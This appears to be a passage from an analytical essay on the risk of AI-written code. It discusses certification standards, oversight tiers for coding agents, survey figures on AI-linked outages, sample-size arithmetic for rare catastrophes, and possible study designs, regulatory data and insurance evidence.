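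The standard for medical software, IEC 62304, has three classes based on the harm a failure could cause: no injury, minor injury, and serious injury or death. When manufacturers choose the class, they have to assume that the software will fail, which removes the likelihood of an error from the expected-loss formula and leaves only the harm. They can justify a lower class if something outside the software limits the harm, such as a mechanical part that caps the dose. The highest class adds requirements such as a detailed design for each unit of the program.

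These classes don't depend on the code's length or on who wrote it. A short program that controls a pump can be in the highest class, while thousands of lines that print the pump's usage report are in the lowest.

### What regulators say about AI-written code

The three standards predate coding agents, but their requirements still apply to code that an agent writes. Under DO-178C, if a firm uses a tool to skip or shorten a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output, the firm has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works reliably. An AI can therefore write flight software as long as the firm verifies the code as it would verify a programmer's. If the firm wants to replace a required review with an AI's approval, it has to qualify the AI. That will be hard if the model can respond differently to the same request.

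AI may also save less money in this field than in a web shop. Much of the cost of Level A software comes from producing the evidence for certification, and writing the code faster doesn't reduce that cost.

Regulators have recently written more about AI inside products than about AI that writes a product's code. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance covers medical devices that contain AI, and a November 2025 proposal by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covers AI in aviation systems. If an AI agent writes an ordinary program for a pump, the finished pump may contain no AI.

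In September 2025 the Bank of Thailand required human participation or oversight when banks use AI for strategic functions, such as approving loans, new accounts and transfers. Kang (2026) argues in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* that the requirement should extend to AI that writes the code for those functions, because the bank is responsible for the code whoever wrote it. This interpretation is reasonable, but no regulator has confirmed it. Kang also notes that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act call for oversight in proportion to the risk but don't specify how programmers should arrange it.

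### Graduated oversight

Kang, who works for the technology firm DoiT International, proposed in June 2026 that a program choose one of three levels of oversight for each coding task. The choice would depend on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo a release without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

For a change to the bank's loan approval rules, a person must approve the agent's plan before it writes any code, and approve the release afterwards. For a new date filter in the bank's mobile app, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the release. For a tool that only the bank's programmers use, the agent can release the code without approval, while software monitors it for problems. At every level, the system keeps records, such as test results, so that an auditor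 can later check what happened.

Kang estimates that banks would keep 84–97% of their speed without oversight, compared with 45–65% if people supervised every task as closely as they would supervise the loan rules. Nobody has measured this in a bank. Kang assumes that 60–80% of tasks need no human approval and run at 95–100% of full speed, so a high result was almost certain.

The published rules can also weaken oversight when code moves closer to customers, although Kang claims to prove that a higher risk never has this effect. The program checks whether code serves customers directly before it checks whether its own assessment is uncertain. As a result, an uncertain assessment triggers the strictest oversight for an internal task but only the middle level for the same task in an app for customers.

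Similarly, under the rules, permanent harm and personal data matter only for code that serves customers indirectly, so a script that permanently deletes employees' health records could count as internal and run without anyone's approval. Both gaps are easy to close, but they show that even a short list of rules can misclassify dangerous work.

A task can move to lighter oversight after 20 releases in a row without trouble, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of its changes and the compliance staff agree. But 20 releases can easily miss rare errors. If one release in 100 causes a visible problem, there is an 82% chance that 20 in a row will show none.

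### The case against sorting in advance

The most basic objection is that people are bad at guessing which code is critical. Kang's examples assign the lightest oversight to adding a field to an internal log, the record a program keeps of what it does. But if the field contains passwords, everyone who can read the log can read them. In December 2021, attackers began to take over servers through Log4j, a widely used library for writing logs. They only had to get a server to log a specially written piece of text. Few people would have marked error-handling code for special attention either, yet Yuan and colleagues found that small mistakes in it brought down large data systems.

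The method can respond to uncertainty, but Kang acknowledges that dangerous work gets too little oversight when the program has high confidence in a wrong label.

Mislabeling a few critical changes can do a lot of damage. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 1,000 are critical, and 5% of the critical ones contain an error. Strict checks catch 99% of errors and light checks catch 80%. If all the critical changes got light checks, ten critical errors would escape each year. If the firm sorts its changes and labels 95% of the critical ones correctly, the number falls to about one. About half of the remaining risk comes from the 50 mislabeled changes, which get only light checks. Even perfect checks on the other 950 would prevent only the other half, so the firm would then gain more from better sorting than from stricter review.

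A correct label can also go out of date. A function that rounds prices in a newsletter is harmless until another programmer uses it for invoices. Kang's program looks for such connections in the code, and a new link to a regulated function immediately leads to stricter oversight. The program probably would not have detected the finance office linking its budget to the hospital analyst's spreadsheet, or the clinic uploading its patient data, because neither event changed the code.

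Sorting programs by risk is useful because reviewers have limited time. If button colours got the same strict checks as payment code, reviewers would have to rush the payment code. But a program should be sorted again when its use changes. A firm can require a new assessment whenever a program gets access to real customer data or another department starts to rely on its results. Restricting what each program can access, as Replit planned to do with separate databases, also limits the damage if a program is sorted wrongly.

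## What evidence would decide the question

Suppose AI writes 70% of a firm's changes, and those changes are exactly as risky as the ones the programmers write. If 100 changes cause outages in a year, about 70 of them will be AI-written. An accurate report that AI code was behind most of the outages therefore wouldn't show that AI had made outages more likely.

To find that out, the firm has to divide the number of outages involving each kind of change, AI-written or human-written, by the number of changes of that kind. Suppose it merged 7,000 AI-written changes and 3,000 human ones. If 70 of the 100 outages involved AI-written changes, the rate would be 1% for both. If 85 did, the rate would be 1.2% for AI-written changes and 0.5% for human ones. If 50 did, the AI-written changes would be safer, at 0.7% against 1.7%.

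### Four in five organisations

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an October article on the trade site LeadDev, reported that 81% of engineering leaders had seen an incident or outage linked to AI. The figure comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo. The firm questioned 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with mission-critical software in July and August.

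LeadDev summarised the survey as showing that four in five organisations have had outages "as a result of AI code", but the figure covers any production incident or service outage linked to the organisation's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. An incident can be much milder than an outage, and the code at fault may not have come from an AI. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led people to misdiagnose the cause of an issue. If engineers spent three hours fixing the wrong thing on an AI's advice, their manager could fairly blame the tool for prolonging the outage, even if a person wrote the faulty code.

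The survey also measured whether a firm had at least one such incident, and large firms make a lot of changes. In 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms change their technology. The firms in its sample averaged 35,000 production changes each in 2019, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, and 1.6% of changes led to incidents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. At that rate of change, a firm makes 17,500 changes in six months. If AI writes 70% of them and only one in 7,400 of those causes an incident that someone links to AI, 81% of such firms will have had at least one.

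One in 7,400 is less than a hundredth of the FCA's rate. The two sources count different incidents, and a senior manager hears about only some of them, so the gap doesn't show that AI-written code is a hundred times safer. But a figure consistent with such a low rate can't show that AI-written code is dangerous.

Other surveys have the same problem, and their answers vary with the wording:

- In a survey for New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 82% of 200 American technology managers reported a production failure tied to AI code within six months, according to Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*.
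- Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* gives 89% for any AI-related production incident and 25% for a complete outage, from 500 respondents. Qodo sells AI code review.
- In Aikido's *State of AI, Developers, & Security* (2026), one in five of 450 respondents reported a serious incident linked to AI code. Aikido sells security tools.

Qodo found that 40% of firms with more than 10,000 employees had suffered an AI-caused outage. It links this to weaker checking, since only 68% of these firms had automatic checks. But a bigger firm also has more chances to fail. If every AI-written change carried the same risk, making about 1.8 times as many changes would be enough to raise a firm's chance of an outage from 25% to 40%.

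Some figures come closer to comparing AI-generated code with human code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports New Relic's finding that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as peer-reviewed human code, but doesn't give the number of changes of either kind. Lightrun (2026), another vendor, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production, but gives no figure for human code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), a post by the blogger paddo, points out that New Relic's survey doesn't link reviewed changes to their later failures. Without that link, the survey can't show whether the code that reviewers liked was the code that broke.

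A rate per change at least accounts for the number of changes. Riftmap, a software vendor, cites a benchmark by Cortex in which incidents per pull request rose 23.5% in a year while pull requests per author rose 20%, so incidents per author rose about 48%. But the rate covers both human and AI changes, and firms may have become better at recording incidents. Google's 2025 DORA report, a survey of nearly 5,000 professionals, found that AI use was associated with less stable software. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* notes that the survey didn't show that AI-generated programs caused more failures, and that the larger number of changes was part of the problem.

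### Benchmarks and reverts

Benchmark scores, however high, can't settle whether AI programming errors are tolerable or catastrophic. An agent whose score rises from 85% to 95% makes a third as many changes that fail the tests. But if the tests have always missed its most expensive mistakes, the losses of a firm using the agent might hardly fall.

Revert counts exclude errors that engineers repair with a new change, and a firm with better monitoring may revert more changes just because it notices more problems. The outcomes in Tran and colleagues' study of Google's C++ don't include outages or the size of losses, so even a revert ratio far below 0.9 wouldn't rule out a few very expensive errors.

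### How many changes it takes

The dispute depends heavily on events so rare that most firms have never had one. Suppose a firm wants to show that AI-written changes cause a catastrophe at most once per million changes. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* changes without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one for which

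(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is practically −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To bring this upper bound down to one per million, the firm needs 3 million changes without a catastrophe. At 10,000 changes a year, that takes 300 years. If one catastrophe occurs in that time, the firm needs about 4.7 million changes in total. One year without a catastrophe rules out only rates above one in 3,300.

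Even one catastrophic error per million changes may be too many. If each causes a $50 million loss, the average cost is $50 per change, which is all that AI saved per change in the earlier example.

The bound also doesn't show whether AI is worse than programmers. Suppose programmers cause one catastrophe per million changes, AI causes two, and each group makes *n* changes. The expected difference between the two counts is *n* × 10⁻⁶, but the actual difference will vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count equals its average, so the variance of the difference is 3*n* × 10⁻⁶. The square root of that is the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the chance variation.

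Researchers usually set two requirements. Under the 5% significance level, two equally safe groups should produce a "significant" difference only one time in 20, so the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. With 80% power, the study should detect a real difference four times out of five, so the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. This gives

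*n* × 10⁻⁶ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*n* × 3 × 10⁻⁶)

*n* = 2.8² × 3 × 10⁶ ≈ 24 million

Each group needs about 24 million changes. In a study of that size, people and AI together would cause about 70 catastrophes, for a total of $3.5 billion in losses at $50 million each.

Bigger differences and more common events need far fewer changes:

| Rate for programmers | Rate for AI | Changes needed in each group |
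|---|---|---:|
| 1 per million | 2 per million | 24 million |
| 1 per million | 10 per million | about 1 million |
| 100 per million | 200 per million | about 240,000 |
| 1.6% | 2% | about 17,000 |

The last row uses the FCA's rate for ordinary incidents as its baseline, and an average firm in the FCA's sample would make enough changes in a year to detect a 25% increase. So a large bank could find out quite soon whether AI causes that many more ordinary incidents, but no bank could find out on its own whether AI doubles the rate of catastrophes.

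All of these numbers apply only if the events are independent. If one model writes the same vulnerability into a hundred programs, the hundred failures provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would, so the study has to be larger.

### Cars and flight computers

Kalra and Paddock did the same arithmetic for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

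Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic because the figures assume that the human death rate is known exactly. Nobody has a reliable rate of catastrophes for human-written code. If programmers were known to cause two catastrophes per million changes and AI caused one, a study of about 8 million AI-written changes could show the difference. If the study also had to measure the human rate, it would need 24 million changes in each group. A good record of human errors would therefore make AI much easier to judge, but human-written code is becoming scarcer at the firms that keep the best records.

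Evidence from a car's design and earlier tests can supplement evidence from the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reworked RAND's calculation using Bayesian statistics, which combine both kinds of evidence. In an example that allowed for 43 deaths during testing, every method still required a prohibitive number of miles, and the most cautious required 10 to 20 times as many as the others.

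Any change to the software also makes the earlier miles less relevant. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a change to the code even invalidates the statistical evidence from past driving. AI models change faster than cars' software. If a firm had to start counting again with every new model, it might never reach 3 million changes with any of them. Counting all models together is reasonable only if newer ones aren't worse in some rare cases, and nobody has measured those cases.

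Aircraft software faces stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

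They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs already removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug is harder to find because it causes so few failures.

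Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A program that receives one input a month and can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing by Butler and Finelli's formula. A monthly payroll run is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But each test also needs a correct answer to compare with, and the simulated months would have to include unusual but realistic cases, such as an employee who moves to another country halfway through a tax year.

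Code also has an advantage over cars in volume. In September 2026, agents opened pull requests on GitHub fast enough to fill a group of 24 million in under a week. Many were for hobby projects that could never cause a catastrophe, and GitHub has no record of what happened after most of them went live. Linking changes to their consequences is therefore a bigger obstacle than finding enough changes.

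### Who wrote the change that failed?

A firm could connect its outages to AI-written code by recording in each incident report which change caused the failure, how much of it an AI wrote, which model it was and who reviewed the change. To calculate how often AI-written changes cause outages, and not only AI's share of the outages, the firm would need the same facts about changes that caused no trouble.

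The evidence has to include authorship recorded while the code is being written, because after an outage an engineer may prefer to blame the AI, and a manager who chose the AI may prefer to blame the engineer. Google already records authorship this way, so it is one of the few firms that could link authorship to outages and losses. The records should also cover settings and data, because in paddo's reading of four outage reports, none of the failures began with a pull request.

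The main confounder (a difference between the groups that could explain the result) is that people choose which work to give the AI. If engineers keep the payment code for themselves, AI will look safe. Grouping changes by size, month and team makes the comparison fairer, but two 90-line changes by the same team can still carry very different risks, so researchers would also have to group changes by what the code does.

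When AI writes more of the code, people may also review it less. An Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that some colleagues rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". According to paddo, the analytics company Faros AI found that merges without any review had risen by 31.3% in data from 22,000 developers. If incidents rise after a firm adopts AI, the code may be worse, or people may have stopped reading it. Customers lose just as much either way, but in the second case the firm can fix the problem by restoring review.

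### Letting a lottery choose the teams

Assigning agents by lottery can keep people's choice of work from biasing the comparison. Suppose a firm has 200 teams and gives agents to 50 more each quarter, in random order. In any quarter before the last, it can compare the teams that have agents with those still waiting. Anything that affects all the teams, such as better monitoring, cancels out.

The main weakness of this design is that the teams may not stay separate. A waiting team can use a library that an agent edited, and an impatient programmer can use a private account. It may also be too late for many firms to run the trial, since most already have agents. O'Reilly, a publisher of books for programmers, reports that METR found controlled measurement nearly impossible, even with paid participants, because the developers most enthusiastic about AI will no longer work without it. Those who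 still take part may benefit less from AI or use it less skilfully.

A firm could randomise the checking instead. After ordinary changes by both kinds of author passed the normal checks, it would send a random sample through an extra, much stricter review. If the reviewers didn't know who wrote what, the errors they found would give an estimate of how many slip past the normal checks. No one would have to give up AI, and customers would be at least as well protected as before. The estimate would still leave out errors that both reviews miss, so the firm would also need to track later failures.

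Employers hold the data for all of these experiments. A firm that sells coding agents has a reason to withhold a bad result. It could reduce the suspicion that it is doing so by giving an outside body the plan and the measures of success before the experiment starts, and by agreeing to publish the results whatever they are.

### Counting losses and waiting for them

To weight incidents by severity, researchers should record how much money customers lost, how many people's data leaked, how many hours a service was down and whether anyone was harmed. They should also publish how many incidents caused losses above several thresholds, such as $10,000, $1 million and $50 million, because a single large loss can dominate the average.

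The main confounder is the number of users. If the firms with the most users also rely most on AI, AI's errors will look more harmful than human errors because they reach more people. The data are also scattered. When a hospital's software fails, the firm that made it knows what it refunded, the firm's insurer knows the claims, and only the hospital knows which patients had to wait.

Comparisons of failures also depend on the age of the code, because latent errors take time to surface. Suppose a firm releases the same amount of code every month while AI's share rises steadily from 29% to 69% in a year, roughly as it did at Google. At the end of the year, the average age is 5.2 months for AI-written code and 6.8 months for human code. If both contain the same number of latent errors and these surface at a steady rate, the AI-written code will have had 24% fewer failures simply because it is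 newer.

A fairer study would follow each change for a fixed period, such as a year, and leave out changes that aren't yet old enough. It should follow some changes for longer, because the error that brought down Microsoft 365 in November 2026 ran for more than three months without visible problems, and others will show up only at the end of a tax year or on a leap day. Over that time, people edit and delete code, so researchers have to record when each piece disappears. If teams rewrite AI-written code sooner than human-written code, it may fail less often only because less of it remains. Employers have this history in their codebases and incident records.

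### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have done serious harm but didn't. For example, the first stage of a release might reveal the error, or an engineer might find a public folder of medical records before any stranger has opened it. Near misses should be far more common than catastrophes, so comparing them requires less data. If programmers cause 100 near misses per million changes and AI causes 200, about 240,000 changes from each group can show the difference, which is a hundredth of the number needed to compare catastrophes directly.

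Near misses are useful as an early signal only if they turn into catastrophes about equally often in AI-written and human-written code. If AI makes many obvious mistakes that the first stage always catches and very few subtle ones, a high near-miss rate would exaggerate the danger. Differences in reporting are an even bigger confounder. A team that encourages people to report near misses will seem more dangerous than one where people keep quiet, so the same automatic rules should identify near misses in both groups. Firms hold the release and monitoring logs, and few have a reason to publish them.

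### A regulator that counted a million changes

The FCA's 2021 review shows how a regulator can gather this evidence. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), the FCA analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. It also sent out two questionnaires, one of them for the firms' boards, and held workshops with the industry. It found that 1.6% of the changes led to incidents, 13,767 in total. These figures don't quite match, because 13,767 is less than 1.4% of a million, so the percentage may refer to a smaller set of changes.

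According to Osborne Clarke, the review found that changes caused 24% of the high-severity incidents that affected customers. The rest had other causes, so a study of AI-written code that counted every outage would dilute its result. The FCA found that major changes led to more incidents than smaller ones. Its figures also linked older technology to more failed and emergency changes, and long-established governance to more successful ones. A comparison of AI and human authors would have to allow for all three factors.

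The data are from 2019, before coding agents existed, so they provide a rare human baseline. They are not directly comparable with a bank's AI-written changes today, because banks have also changed their monitoring and systems since then. If the FCA repeated the review and asked whether a human or an AI wrote each change, it could compare the two groups within the same firms and the same year.

A million changes would be enough to study ordinary incidents but too few to study catastrophes. For those, regulators could pool their records across several years and countries. In 2019 the FCA received reports of nearly 1,000 "material" incidents, and changes caused 17% of them, according to Moyle, Traill and Tyndall. That is about 170 incidents serious enough to study one by one. Dividing them by the million changes would not give a valid rate, because the reports also came from firms outside the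 sample.

### Insurance and the new European laws

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices could be more informative than a vendor's survey. If insurers with several years of claims charged a firm the same whether people or AI wrote its code, that would be good evidence that AI errors are tolerable. A large surcharge that remained after those years of claims would favour the view that they are catastrophic. The main confounder is that prices also reflect competition, legal costs and the limit on what a policy pays. For example, the price of a policy that pays at most $10 million reveals little about the risk of a $50 million loss.

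An insurer's decision to exclude a risk is harder to interpret than the price it charges to cover one. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer may use one because it expects large losses, or because it has no data for setting a price. General liability policies also mainly cover injuries and property damage. Firms usually insure against software mistakes with professional and cyber policies, so claims under those would be better evidence.

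The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it has yet to produce evidence from court cases. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, which may reveal provenance records. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or a breach of privacy on its own, so a leaked customer list might never appear in these cases.

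The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could produce data sooner. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of connected products and software to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which are well placed to keep a European count. But the act doesn't require makers to state whether a person or an AI wrote the vulnerable code, and it doesn't cover ordinary failures such as a wrong price. Adding that question to the report form would help, as long as somebody also counted the products that had no reports.

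### Results that should change minds

Both sides should agree on the thresholds before they see any data. Otherwise people who think errors are tolerable can dismiss every disaster as bad management, and people who think errors are catastrophic can say the disaster is still to come. The thresholds below are one proposal. A result between them, or a study too small to distinguish them, shouldn't change anyone's view much.

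For software whose failure could kill people, even the best result in the table wouldn't be enough, because no study of this size can confirm a target of one failure per billion hours. Makers of such software would still need proofs, physical limits and other evidence that doesn't depend on counting failures.

| What to measure | Result that counts against "tolerable" | Result that counts against "catastrophic" |
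|---|---|---|
| Incidents per change within a year of release, for similar AI-written and human-written changes | AI's rate is at least 25% higher | AI's rate is equal or lower, and the study is large enough to rule out a 25% increase |
| Losses per AI-written change beyond those from human code, including losses to outsiders | They exceed what AI saves | They stay below the saving even if unseen disasters happen at the highest rate that the data allow |
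| Severe near misses per change, with the same automatic reporting for both | AI has at least twice as many | AI has no more than programmers do |
| Failures in code that is one to three years old | AI-written code fails clearly more often than human code of the same age | AI-written code fails no more often than human code of the same age |
| Severe errors that a stricter, blind review finds in changes that passed the normal checks | It finds at least twice as many per AI-written change | It finds no more per AI-written change |
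| Severe incidents per year in an industry where AI triples the number of changes | They triple as well, and investigators trace the increase to those changes | They stay level for several years, with no weakening of reporting |
| Insurance prices after several years of claims | Insurers charge much more for AI-written code, or still refuse to cover it | Insurers cover both kinds of code at the same price, with limits high enough to include very large losses |
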